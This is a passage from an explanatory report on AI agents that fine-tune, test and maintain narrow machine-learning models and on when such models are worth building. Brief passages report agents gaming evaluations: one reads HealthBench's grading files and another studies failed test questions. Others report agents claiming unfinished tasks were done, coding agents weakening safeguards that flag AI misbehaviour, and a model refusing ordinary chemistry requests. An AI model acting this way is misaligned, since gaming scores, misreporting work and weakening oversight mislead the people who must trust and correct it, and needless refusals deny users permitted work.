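| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.8 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Ordering economic events | 26.0 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| Financial questions | 49.4 | 69.9 | 83.3 |
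| Using tools | 58.2 | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Chinese legal tasks | 24.2 | 40.9 | 51.2 |
| Computer science questions | 53.2 | 58.1 | 85.3 |

The small model outperformed one about 140 times its size on five of the ten tasks. It did best on tasks with a standard output format, such as a set of labels or a structured note, and worst on computer science, which covers 26 subfields. Fine-tuning teaches conventions more easily than broad knowledge. The clinical-notes result needs some caution because the score measures word overlap with a reference note, so a model can improve its score by learning the style of the notes without getting more of the medicine right.

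TREX also picks the best of its 20 rounds by the same measure that guides the search, which probably inflates the gains. It studies wrong answers, too. The judge in the previous experiment counted a similar practice as cheating, when Opus 4.6 looked up the function-calling questions its model had failed and generated training examples to match. Studying failures is ordinary engineering as long as the final test uses different questions.

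The experiments that tested the search method on its own covered only two tasks. On these, the tree search improved more steadily than always extending the best round or the latest one. Brilliantov and colleagues found almost no difference between such rules on Kaggle problems, and two tasks are too few to show that fine-tuning is different. The choice of language model had a clearer effect. Out of 200 attempts to improve on the baselines, the Researcher produced 38 improvements with Gemini 3 Pro and 17 with Qwen3-Next-80B. About 70 percent of Gemini's attempts refined the existing examples or generated new ones.

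### Testing only the data decisions

When an agent controls the whole fine-tuning process, it can improve its final score through better data, a better training method or more efficient use of the hardware, and the score does not show how much each contributed. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixes everything except the data. The agent submits a training set, a standard procedure trains the same starting model on it, and the agent sees the score and tries again, up to 20 times in 24 hours. The rules forbid the agent to go through the examples one by one, so it has to process the data with code and small auxiliary models. After the last round, the model with the best visible score is evaluated on a second test that the agent has never seen.

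In the first task, the agent repairs a dataset of about 40,000 function-call examples, some deliberately corrupted with errors such as wrong arguments or calls that do not match the request. It selects or fixes up to 16,000 of them.

In the second task, the agent organizes data for a search model, which learns to match questions with passages that answer them. The model learns most from wrong passages that look right, so the agent has to find these without including passages that do answer the question.

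The third task is to construct data that teaches new facts. The starting model, Talkie, learned only from English text published before 1931. The agent turns Wikipedia summaries into questions and answers. During training, a frozen copy of Talkie answers the questions given the relevant passage, and the model in training learns to give the same answers without it. The hidden test checks whether the trained model still knows what it knew before.

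Seven general models each made three attempts at every task. The table gives the range of their average scores.

| Test | Simple baseline | Human expert | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, visible | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.8–82.0 |
| Function calls, hidden | 55.2 | 60.2 | 57.3–59.4 |
| Search, visible | 34.4 | 40.6 | 36.2–40.5 |
| Search, hidden | 31.1 | 34.8 | 26.2–30.2 |
| New facts, visible | 39.1 | 48.4 | 48.4–60.6 |
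| Old facts, hidden | 47.8 | 48.6 | 47.2–50.4 |

The function-call result is impressive because the agents worked from corrupted data and nearly matched the expert's reference, which used the uncorrupted data. Their repairs also helped on the hidden test. In one case, GLM-5.2 worked out that wrong argument values were lowering the score. It converted numbers stored as text but left non-numeric identifiers unchanged, even though the function descriptions were inconsistent about types.

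The agents beat the expert by up to 12 points at teaching new facts, but this expert was a weak baseline who mined the text with keywords and rules, without a language model. Kimi-3, the strongest agent on the task, gained 2.6 points late in its best run by using fewer questions per source and adding paraphrases of each question.

Every agent's search improved the visible score, but the resulting model did worse on the hidden collections than a model trained on a random selection of the data. GPT-5.6-Sol had the best visible average and the worst hidden one. Correcting a false example should help on any test, but choosing which sources to emphasize can favor the collections used for the visible score.

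Yuan, Li and colleagues also tested whether agents understand what their changes do. In separate runs, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-3 had to predict each visible score, but not the hidden one, before training. On search, their forecasts were off by an average of 0.6 and 1.6 points, so after some feedback they could roughly predict how a change would affect the visible score.

### Tasks without a clean score

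General agents can already make useful specialists in a day or less when software can check the output and suitable examples exist. The function-calling models and the 1.7-billion-parameter models that beat a far larger one are good evidence for this. The requirement that is harder to meet is that a higher score means a better model.

Giving an agent several scores to optimize can work better than giving it one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained models to reduce ten faults, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. Each agent worked on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7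 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents relied on public benchmarks that already existed for all ten faults.

Creative writing and health advice have no exact answers, so Rank and colleagues used a language model to grade them. The agents' models scored 7.8 on writing and 18.8 on health, while the official versions scored 70.2 and 43.3. The grading alone can't explain these gaps, because the agents' models failed similarly on competition mathematics. But a grader gives agents something new to exploit. Kimi K2.5 read the files that define how HealthBench scores an answer and wrote training data to match, which could raise the score without improving the advice.

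When there is no score, a person has to judge the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous in this situation, because flawed human judgment lets their errors through. They limit their own claims to faults that people can already measure. Many problems in AI research have no such measure, and Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early tests that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

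Many uses in the long tail fall between these cases. A company that wants a small model to draft replies to complaints has thousands of old replies but no way to measure how good a reply is. It could have staff grade a few hundred, train a grader on those grades, and let an agent use the grader's scores to improve the small model. It would also need to hide some of the staff's grades from the agent and grade new replies by hand before relying on the result.

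## Agents that maintain many production models

A company must maintain a production model for as long as people use it, whereas an agent in a Kaggle competition is done once it submits its predictions. Agents have begun to do much of the work of maintaining production models, mostly at large advertising and recommendation businesses.

### What maintenance involves

Production models are subject to drift, a change in the world or in the incoming data that makes their past training less useful. An ad ranker trained on clicks from December was not trained on January's new ads, and by January people have stopped shopping for Christmas presents. Engineers detect drift by comparing predictions with what people did. If a model predicts that 3 percent of viewers will click and only 2 percent do, its calibration, the ratio of predicted to actual clicks, is 1.5 instead of 1. Purchases can take days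 to show up, so some tools try to detect a decline in performance before the true outcomes are known. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, lists one called NannyML.

The usual remedy is a refresh, in which engineers train the same design again on recent data. A refresh also changes the baseline, the version they compare proposed changes against. Suppose the ranker in service has an error of 0.800, a new design trained on newer data gets 0.794, and the old design retrained on the same newer data gets 0.795. The new design then accounts for only 0.001 of the 0.006 improvement. Training also involves some randomness, so two runs of the old design might differ by that much. Engineers have to train the baseline more than once to learn how large a difference chance can produce.

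When a change helps a model, engineers can try it on similar models. Each new version goes through launch review before it reaches all users. Reviewers look at its scores on past data and the results of an A/B test, which gives the new model to a random share of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's.

### The Ranking Engineer Agent

In March 2026, Meta announced the Ranking Engineer Agent, which runs experiments on its ad-ranking models. An engineer and the agent first write a plan. The agent's ideas come from a database of past experiments, including failed ones, and from a research component that studies the model's current configuration and proposes new strategies. Under a typical plan, the agent tests the ideas separately, combines the promising ones, and spends the rest of the budget on the best combinations. The agent estimates the plan's computing needs for the engineer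 to approve.

Training jobs take hours or days, so the agent shuts down after submitting one. A background system restarts the agent when the job ends and gives it the saved record of its work so far, which lets one project continue for weeks.

When a job fails, the agent consults a runbook, a list of common failures and what to do about them. It drops jobs that have clearly run out of memory or whose error has exploded, and tries to debug infrastructure faults itself. It can also change the plan within limits engineers have set. Engineers therefore check on it periodically and don't have to be there when a job crashes at night.

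Meta claims a fivefold gain in engineering output. Three engineers produced launch proposals for eight models, work that previously took two engineers per model, or 16 in total, which is 5.3 times as many. Meta also says that early users went from one proposal to five in the same period. Both figures count proposals, which may fail launch review, and neither includes the people who built the agent (the announcement thanks 29 people).

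The other headline result is harder to interpret. Meta says the agent's work "doubled average model accuracy over baseline" across six models, but does not say how it measured accuracy. A literal doubling is hard to believe for a mature ranker, since other campaigns by Meta's agents have cut error by 2 to 4 percent. Elsewhere in the announcement Meta compares the agent with "baseline approaches", so it may mean that the agent's improvements were on average twice as large as those from earlier methods, which would be a much smaller but still good result.

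### A-MLE's stages and shared record

Gao and colleagues, who include many of the same engineers, published a fuller account in September 2026. Their system, A-MLE, uses a single agent and divides the work into five stages. An engineer makes a decision after each of the first four.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | Proposes techniques, with reasons, from the model's current state and earlier attempts | Whether to approve an idea or substitute another |
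| Exploration strategy | Plans which ideas to test alone and which to combine | Which experiments to run, and with how much computing |
| Experiment execution | Edits and tests the code, trains the model, and fixes or retries failed jobs | Whether the results and statistics are sound enough for a proposal |
| Result analysis | Compares results with the latest baseline, checks separate groups of ads and users, and writes the proposal | What to revise before the usual review |
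| Shared record | Saves the outcome for work on other models | Nothing in advance, though engineers can review each entry |

The shared record is a set of text files, some about techniques and some about models, in a version-control system like those programmers use for code. Each technique's file lists the kinds of model the technique suits. When the agent starts on a new model, it looks for techniques that have worked on similar ones, and at the end it adds its own result, good or bad.

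Gao and colleagues say this transfer between models produced the agent's strongest results. The agent tried self-supervised pretraining, which first trains a model on unlabeled data, on at least eight models, and the changes passed human review on most of them. General changes to the training algorithm had mixed results on a similar number of models. The agent did worse on models whose baselines had recently changed a lot, because its ideas suited the earlier versions.

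An experiment at YouTube supports keeping a detailed record. Wang and colleagues had an agent try 70 ideas for improving how a model trains, running each setup six times. Removing the history of earlier attempts hurt the results about as much as replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. That history covered a single model, though, so the experiment provides less evidence about sharing techniques between models.

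### What Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues tested A-MLE at three levels of difficulty. The easiest consisted of single-step questions and edits, such as changing a training job's settings, and A-MLE got 68 percent of them right. A language model with no machine learning tools got 8 percent, which is no surprise because it couldn't look up private configurations. An agent with general machine learning tools but no knowledge of Meta's ranking systems got 16 percent. This result is more informative, since it suggests that tools are of little use to an agent that doesn't know how the company's systems work.

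The next level covered four routine jobs: refreshing a baseline, repeating a baseline to measure its variation, comparing a model with an edited copy, and evaluating a batch of finished models. Gao and colleagues report that A-MLE completed all four reliably, and that the better language models averaged in the high 90s for completeness while the weaker ones could not run the jobs at all.

At the hardest level, the agent had to find the best improvement it could. On one small experimental model, enlarging the design based on a single idea cut prediction error by 0.44 percent, several rounds of design changes cut it by 0.58 percent, and combining design ideas with ideas for more efficient training cut it by 2.56 percent. The results span two generations of the system, so better software may explain part of the increase. They were measured on past data, without an A/B test.

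Gao and colleagues conclude that the gains were largest on the long tail, but they give no breakdown by model, so readers cannot check this. The claim is plausible, because a neglected model probably has more easy improvements left. It is also the claim that matters most to companies with many models. A list of each model's gain beside the time engineers had already spent on it would largely settle the question.

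### How A-MLE fails

The paper lists five recurring failures:

- The agent calls functions that do not exist in the training software. Checks catch this before training starts, but waste some computing.
- Somebody refreshes the baseline while the agent is working, and its gain disappears.
- The agent mistakes a temporary infrastructure fault for a failed idea and abandons it.
- The agent recommends a change after one run, when results vary too much for one run to be convincing.
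- Weaker language models invent job identifiers or claim to have finished tasks they have not done. Some models also react oddly to pressure. A competitive prompt produced Claude Sonnet 4.0's best result but made GPT-5 more cautious, and it lost most of its gains.

A stronger language model should make up fewer functions and job identifiers. But it can't stop baselines from moving or computers from failing, which are problems for human engineers too. This is partly why Gao and colleagues think reliability depends more on the harness than on the language model. Their harness now reruns noisy results automatically and is better at distinguishing machine failures from bad ideas.

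### A month on one search ranker

Li and colleagues describe a 31-day campaign that went much further on a single model, a Meta search ranker. In each round, the agents trained about seven modified versions alongside a repeat of the current model, called a variance probe. They kept a version only if its error was at least 0.0005 lower than the probe's. They kept 325 of 1,097 versions, and the error fell about 3.4 percent, from 0.6611 to 0.6388.

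That threshold is the average difference between earlier repeat runs, so some useless changes would pass by chance, about one in five if the differences follow a normal distribution. All seven versions are also compared with the same probe, so if that probe happens to train badly, every version looks better. Li and colleagues sensibly describe the 325 as search decisions, and report that some of the changes they kept made the model worse.

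The total gain is about 45 times the threshold, far too large to be explained by chance in a single run. In an A/B test lasting more than a week, the new ranker raised the number of searches by 0.23 percent, with a margin of error of 0.15. It also beat a refreshed version of the old ranker, so newer training data does not explain the result.

Engineers did not approve each round, but they did intervene. An earlier version of the system had optimized a measure of click prediction that gave too much credit for searches with an obvious result, and gains on that measure often did not carry over to real users. The agents could not detect this because they did not run the A/B tests. Engineers replaced the measure with one that gave 70 percent of the weight to what people did after clicking. They also steered the agent away from adjusting the training algorithm after all eight attempts had failed.

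The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, and 2,798 attempts failed or needed a retry, mostly because of infrastructure faults. That much compute can be justified for such a heavily used ranker. An agent working on one of the many less-used models would get only a handful of runs, so it would have to rely much more on techniques that had already worked elsewhere.

### Rewriting the code for each chip

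The new search ranker also made pages appear more slowly, and Meta has another agent system, KernelEvolve, for making models run faster. A kernel is a small program that carries out one of a model's operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular kind of chip. Meta uses Nvidia and AMD processors and its own MTIA chips, and every new chip or model design needs new kernels. Chip makers supply kernels for common operations, but Meta's models also use many unusual ones, which may run on a slower general-purpose processor if there is no suitable kernel.

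An engineer names the operation, the chip and the target speed. KernelEvolve retrieves the chip's documentation, and a language model writes several versions of the kernel. Software checks each version's output bit by bit against a trusted output, measures its speed and identifies what slows it down, such as waiting for data from memory. The language model uses this to write the next versions, and the search may cover hundreds. Meta keeps the details of its MTIA chips private, so public language models have not learned to program them and have to rely on the retrieved documentation.

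KernelEvolve raised the number of requests one ads model could handle on Nvidia processors by over 60 percent, even though the model's kernels were already highly optimized. At that rate, the same traffic needs about 38 percent fewer processors. On MTIA chips, it sped up training of another ads model by over 25 percent. The system took hours to do work that would have taken experts weeks.

Searching for faster kernels is easier than improving a ranker because a kernel's output is either right or wrong and its speed can be measured in minutes, whereas measuring a ranker's effect on users takes a week. Meta also uses the records of these searches to train smaller language models that write kernels, with measured speed as the reward. These specialists could eventually take over some of the work from the large general models that produced their training data.

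### Similar systems at other companies

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at NetEase that works on the recommendations in a gaming-community app. *AgentX* (2026) describes one at the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The table lists them with Meta's search agents and YouTube's system. Each company counts something different, so the counts cannot be compared as success rates.

| System | Attempts | Outcome | Who starts A/B tests |
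|---|---|---|---|
| Meta search ranker | 1,097 versions in 31 days | 325 changes kept, combined in one new ranker | Engineers |
| NetEase | 1,586 evaluations over several months | 4 to 5 percent of changes kept, nine launch reviews with gains | Engineers |
| Kuaishou | 374 ideas in three weeks | 10 changes ready to launch | The agent, after human review |
| YouTube | On the order of 100 experiments a week | Seven reported changes, six with a clear gain on the video page | The agent |

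YouTube's system has the most autonomy. One agent proposes and trains new model versions. Another ranks them daily, starts live experiments with the best and stops the unpromising experiments. People supply the initial research idea and review the final measurements. Four of the seven changes also produced a clear gain across YouTube as a whole, of 0.05 or 0.06 percent each. The system also found improvements on a second part of YouTube, which has different data and a different model. Its language-model fees were about $20,000 over six months, far less than an engineer's salary.

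At NetEase, Zhang and colleagues found a problem they call the KEEP ratchet. When a change did well enough in a single run, the software added it to the working version, and the agents built and judged all later changes on top of it. Selection bias therefore had a lasting effect on the model, because useless changes that got lucky stayed in. If 20 such changes each seemed to add 0.001, the logged score would rise by 0.02, but retraining the original and latest versions side by side would show no difference. The software's optional noise check was switched off during the period they audited, and they can't tell how much of the recorded progress was real. Engineers still chose which versions went to A/B tests, so the problem probably wasted computing rather than making recommendations worse. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a run before adopting any change.

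### Repairing drift without supervision

There is little evidence that an agent can repair drift unattended. Such an agent would have to notice that a live model's performance had declined, work out why, retrain the model and deploy the new version without anyone's approval. The nearest example in these systems is A-MLE's baseline refresh, but an engineer requests it, and it involved one experimental model. *Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service* (2026) proposes language-model agents that would together handle data preparation, deployment and drift.

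Retraining does not need a language model. A company can retrain every night on a schedule, and one study cited in the monitoring review used reinforcement learning to detect drift and retrain industrial models. Diagnosing why a model's performance changed is harder. Suppose a software update stops an app from recording purchases on some phones. The ranker now seems to predict too many purchases, just as it would if those users had stopped buying. Automatic retraining would teach it that these users never buy anything, and its measured calibration would return to normal. An agent that read the update's notes and checked the raw records might find the real fault.

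OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents succeed at related work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate for August 1 to October 18 was 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. These rates may not apply to ad rankers, because they cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over at a company that mainly trains large language models.

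OpenAI's 25 percent is far below the result for KernelEvolve, which passed all 250 problems in a standard test of kernel writing, but the tasks differ. A kernel is short, has a correct output to compare against, and gets hundreds of attempts. Serving code has to work with the rest of a large system, and OpenAI's figure counts only tasks the agent finished alone. A low rate also matters more for serving code than it would in an experiment, because mistakes reach users directly.

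Monitoring at 79 percent would be useful as an extra check, but a company could not rely on it alone for 1,000 models. The figure also does not separate missed problems from false alarms, and a missed problem in a live model can do damage for weeks. EconoTimes also notes that OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. For this reason too, an agent that maintains a model should be able to read the model's alarms, but only a person should be able to change them.

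## When a narrow model is worth calling or building

A narrow model may be worth having if it is more accurate than a general model on unusual data, costs less per call, answers faster, behaves more predictably or lets a company keep its data in-house. Otherwise, a company that already pays for a general model could use that instead, even though agents make narrow models cheaper to build and maintain.

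Calling a specialist model as a tool is worthwhile only if it improves the answer, because a company pays to run both the general model and the specialist on each request. Building a narrow model to take over a job from the general model can be worthwhile even if the narrow model is no more accurate, because the company no longer pays to run the general model for that job.

### The break-even volume

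Suppose a job needs *V* calls over the life of a narrow model. The general model costs *g* per call and the narrow model costs *n*. Building the narrow model costs *B*, and maintaining it over its life costs *M*. The general model has no build cost here, because its developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers. The job then costs *gV* with the general model and *B* + *M* + *nV* with the narrow one. The two totals are equal when

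*V* = (*B* + *M*) / (*g* − *n*)

Above this volume the narrow model is cheaper. If *n* is as large as *g*, it never pays.

This example uses invented prices for a simple classification job and ignores maintenance for now. A call to the general model costs $0.002 and a call to the narrow model costs $0.00002, so the narrow model saves $0.00198 per call. It pays for itself after about 10.1 million calls if engineers build it for $20,000, or after about 101,000 calls if an agent builds it for $200. The last column shows what happens if the general model then becomes ten times cheaper.

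| Build cost | Break-even with the general model at $0.002 | Break-even with the general model at $0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10.1 million calls | 111 million calls |
| $200 | 101,000 calls | 1.1 million calls |

Better general agents can therefore lengthen the long tail or shorten it, depending on whether build costs fall faster or more slowly than the general model's price per call. Because *n* is so small, the break-even volume is close to *B* divided by *g*. A job with 500,000 calls doesn't justify a $20,000 model but does justify a $200 one, so cheaper building adds a specialist. If the general model's price then falls tenfold, the job goes back to it.

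The two costs are also connected because the build cost includes the agent's own model calls. If the whole $200 went to fees for the same general model, a tenfold price cut would reduce it to $20 and leave the break-even volume at about 111,000. But the build cost also includes GPU time, test data and someone's time to check the result, and cheaper tokens don't reduce those expenses.

Maintenance matters much more when building is cheap. If monitoring and retraining cost $50 a month for three years, the $200 model costs $2,000 in total, and its break-even volume rises tenfold to about 1 million calls. The same maintenance raises the $20,000 model's break-even volume by only 9 percent.

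The formula also assumes that both models are equally accurate. If the narrow model makes one more mistake per hundred calls and each mistake costs 10 cents, *n* rises by $0.001 and the break-even volume for the $200 model doubles to about 204,000 calls. With two more mistakes per hundred, it never breaks even. If the narrow model makes fewer mistakes than the general one, *n* falls instead, so the narrow model can be worth using even at a higher price per call.

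Real prices can be much higher than these. *FREA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used general models to judge whether proposed chemical reactions would work, at a price of $0.040 to $0.059 per reaction for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. At 5 cents per reaction, a $20,000 specialist would pay for itself after about 400,000 reactions, which is not many in a field where software proposes reactions far faster than chemists can review them.

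### Speed, privacy and predictable behavior

Some jobs, such as Meta's ad ranking, need answers faster than a general model can give them. A narrow model can also do more work on one machine. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026), a model adapted for outlining objects in pictures processed 54 images a minute on one GPU, while two general image generators processed 1.2 and 1.5.

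Privacy favors small models more than narrow ones, since a company with the hardware can run a general model on its own machines. On a personal device, privacy is also a reason to use a narrow model, because the general models that fit are weak. In *AgentFlux*, Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested models on file-management tasks and scored them by the share of the expected tool calls they made. GPT-5-mini, which runs in the cloud, scored 88.4 percent. The best model that fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card scored 58.3 percent, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 16 percent.

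General models can also behave in ways a company has not planned for. In Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues' *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused some requests to predict properties such as solubility. A program that predicts solubility never refuses. Many specialists also return a score, so the user can set a strict threshold for reactions that go straight to the laboratory and a looser one for early ideas. The general models in Yu and colleagues' test returned only a yes or a no. A threshold must be set on suitable data, though. Yu and colleagues set some of theirs on computer-generated reactions, and the specialists then rejected most of the workable reactions in a set that language models had edited.

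### Scientific data

Accuracy is harder to generalize about. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, compared three arrangements on four scientific tasks: a general model alone, a published specialist alone, and an agent that could find the specialist on its machine and write code to run it. The general models were three sizes of Qwen3.5. Each task had 2,160 agent runs, which varied in instructions, time limit and model size. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than a trivial guess, except on the exam questions, where guessing would score 0.25.

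| Task | General model alone | Specialist alone | Agent that can run the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating galaxies' redshift from images | −2.701 | 0.753 | −0.109 |
| Finding the DNA regions that switch genes on | −0.030 | 0.746 | 0.625 |
| Predicting how RNA folds | 0.000 | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| Astronomy exam questions | 0.967 | 0.671 | 0.685 |

The first three tasks need a specialist because the general models essentially could not read a redshift from a galaxy image or a structure from an RNA sequence, while the specialists had learned from large amounts of that kind of data.

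A specialist model is of little use to an agent that can't operate it. The agents did worse than the specialists they were using because they often ran those models badly. More than half of the completed galaxy runs failed to beat a trivial guess by a reasonable margin. Telling the agent how to load the specialist and prepare the data helped more than using a larger general model or allowing more time. The averages include many runs with deliberately poor instructions, so a carefully configured agent would do better.

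The astronomy questions are a clear case of absorption, in which a general model takes over a specialist's task. AstroSage-8B is a language model trained on astronomy, and its developers presented it in 2025 as matching GPT-4o in the subject. By 2026 the general models beat it by 30 points. Yet the agents used AstroSage in 99.8 percent of runs, even when nobody had mentioned it, and scored 28 points lower than the general models did when answering directly. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the specialist as better by default, or never tested their own answers. Companies with old specialists in their tool lists should check whether their agents do the same.

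General models seem most likely to absorb the work of specialists that handle ordinary text. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experiments, reports average scores of 37.3 percent for 24 general models and 25.0 percent for four science-specialized ones, although the groups also differ in size and training. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) reports that Jev, a model built to choose among fixed answers, came close to the leading general models on some knowledge tests but finished behind all 19 comparison models on mathematics.

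Specialists have helped with medical signals. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted three outcomes for heart patients, such as the risk of hospital admission. GPT-4o alone averaged 0.671 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding one specialist that interprets heart ultrasound reports and another that reads electrocardiograms raised this to 0.798. The specialists have 10 million and 46 million parameters and take 1.1 and 2.1 seconds per case, while the whole system takes about 27 seconds. GPT-4o is old, and a current general model may read electrocardiograms much better.

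### Images

Segmentation means marking exactly which pixels belong to an object. Meta's SAM 3 is a specialist model that segments objects from a short phrase such as "red car". *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) reports that every general model it tested was noticeably worse at segmentation than an earlier version of SAM. In *LLMSeg*, Hamdi (2026) got a general model to segment images without any segmentation software. Gemini-3.7-Flash draws a box around each object, then lists the control points of a smooth curve around its edge, and ordinary code fills in the curve. Gemini then looks at the result and corrects it, using up to 18 calls per image.

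Hamdi scored three arrangements from 0 to 100 by how much the predicted and true regions overlapped. ReasonSeg contains indirect questions, and the RefCOCO tests contain descriptions of a particular object.

| Test | SAM 3 alone | Gemini using SAM 3 | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSeg, validation set | 9.9 | 62.0 | 71.5 |
| ReasonSeg, test set | 11.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| RefCOCO, validation set | 42.0 | 73.2 | 71.2 |
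| RefCOCO+, validation set | 33.6 | 68.4 | 67.0 |
| RefCOCOg, validation set | 40.0 | 76.5 | 70.9 |

SAM 3 does badly alone mainly because these tests use long descriptions, while it takes short phrases as input. A language model can turn the descriptions into short phrases. In one example from *SAM 3* (2025), the language model tries both "Mario" and "pixel character" for the same picture.

Gemini alone has overtaken the combination on ReasonSeg's indirect questions, but the combination still leads on seven of the eight RefCOCO sets, by 1.4 to 5.6 points. The specialist is still useful even on ReasonSeg, where SAM 3 with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.1 on the test set. Narrower training still gives the best results on the task it covers. X-SAM, which was fine-tuned for segmentation, scored 85.1 on RefCOCO but only 32.9 on ReasonSeg's validation set.

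Unusual data can favor either a specialist or a general model. Galaxy images are unusual for a general model, whereas manga is unusual for a segmentation specialist trained mostly on photographs. In Di and colleagues' test, Google's general image generator Nano Banana 2 scored 55.4 on manga, while the best of three systems built around segmentation specialists scored 18.0. Specialists still scored higher on more ordinary pictures.

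### Forecasts

A sales forecast depends on past sales and on events not yet reflected in them, such as a holiday. Specialist models such as TimesFM and Chronos learn from large collections of time series and are far smaller than the leading language models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) concludes that language models prompted to forecast numbers directly are fragile and can be less accurate than simple statistical methods.

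*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested three arrangements on 71 tasks where a written note contains information that the numbers lack. TimesFM alone had an error of 0.254. Four language models that reasoned and then wrote the forecast themselves had errors from 0.220 to 0.593. In the third arrangement, TimesFM generates several continuations and a language model picks the ones that fit the note. This combined system had an error between 0.245 and 0.251, whichever language model it used.

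The best result came from a language model alone, but the other three language models did worse than TimesFM. The combination is more reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed in irrelevant sentences from other tasks, the language models' direct forecasts became 20 to 29 percent worse and the combination only about 2 percent worse, because it can only choose among forecasts that are plausible under TimesFM. But it is slow, taking about 89 seconds per forecast. All four language models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the leading models might well forecast better alone.

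Having an agent revise a narrow model's forecast helps more when the event is large. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of ticket sales on a Chinese air route around the Spring Festival. TimesFM alone was off by an average of 131 percent over 23 days because it carried the pre-holiday level through the holiday. An agent that revised the forecast using earlier years' festivals cut the error to 22 percent. The agent could change the forecast only through a few permitted edits, and the software kept the original forecast and a log of each change, which suits a business that has to explain its forecasts. The result covers only one route and one holiday, and TimesFM had no way of knowing the date of the festival.

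### Molecules and reactions

Ostarkov and colleagues compared general models with chemical foundation models, which train on huge numbers of molecular structures and then adapt to a small set of measurements. In each test, the models received 60 molecules with known values and predicted the values of 40 others. GPT-6 Astra beat the best chemical model on all five numerical properties. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, it scored 0.97 against 0.63 for how strongly a molecule interacts with water, and 0.60 against 0.28 for how readily a molecule dissolves in fat.

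Part of the general models' lead may come from memorized answers, since the measurements are public. Ostarkov and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the 60 known values, which should make good predictions impossible. The general models still did unexpectedly well, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well enough to suggest that it had memorized some answers. The models could also have ignored the shuffled values and reasoned from the structures, as a chemist would. Testing on unpublished measurements would show whether memorization contributed.

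A model pretrained on tables of data and given standard chemical descriptors was a stronger competitor than the chemical models. It reached 0.86 on the water test, much closer to Astra's 0.97.

Specialist models remained useful in two situations. The first was predicting whether a molecule blocks BACE1, an enzyme that drug developers target. A chemical model beat Astra there in all 15 repeats, possibly because it was trained on large databases of drug-like molecules. The second was when data was plentiful. In predicting one electronic property, Astra scored 0.85 and a specialist 0.53 with 60 known values, but the gap shrank to 0.93 against 0.91 with 1,000. With 10,000, a specialist reached 0.97, and putting that many values in a general model's prompt becomes impractical.

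Two studies by overlapping groups support different conclusions about how best to judge whether a reaction will work. In *ARMOR*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that small general models were right 54 to 63 percent of the time, the best specialist 87.9 percent, and an agent that combined 13 tools 91.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing among the same tools, was right 85.6 percent of the time, so it would have done better by always using the best specialist. Training a controller to delegate might close that gap.

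But software had generated the unworkable reactions in that test, and a specialist may learn to recognize patterns in the software's output. Yu and colleagues instead had two chemists label 751 reactions from several sources. The chemists judged 33 of the 289 software-generated "failures" to be workable. Measured against the chemists' labels, with scores averaged so that chance is 50, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.0, GPT-6 Astra 65.7 and the best specialist 65.9. The general models had caught up, partly because the specialists' earlier lead depended on an easier test.

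### Training a cheaper replacement

A company can also use the general model to train a narrow model to replace it. In distillation, a strong model, the teacher, labels or writes training examples, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The company pays for the general model once, as part of the build cost *B*, and pays the narrow model's price after that.

Hospitals have to remove names and other identifying details from patient notes before researchers can use them. *SHIELD* (2026) describes a 184-million-parameter model for this task, trained on about 13,000 notes labeled by Gemini 2.5 Flash, that runs on an ordinary processor inside the hospital. Sending the hospital's whole archive of 158 billion tokens to Gemini would cost about $1.39 million at standard prices, or half that at the cheapest rate, and the hospital would pay again for every further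 pass. This comparison leaves out the cost of local computing and of having people annotate 1,394 notes for the dataset.

Labeling can itself become expensive. *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, reduces the cost by sending the teacher mainly the texts on which the student's predictions are least certain. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a language model writes 80 programs that do the labeling. The programs picked the better answer in each of 20,000 pairs, for about a fiftieth of what GPT-4's labels would have cost. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the programs' labels did about as well on familiar data as one trained on GPT-4's labels, and 3.6 to 4 points better on a separate benchmark.

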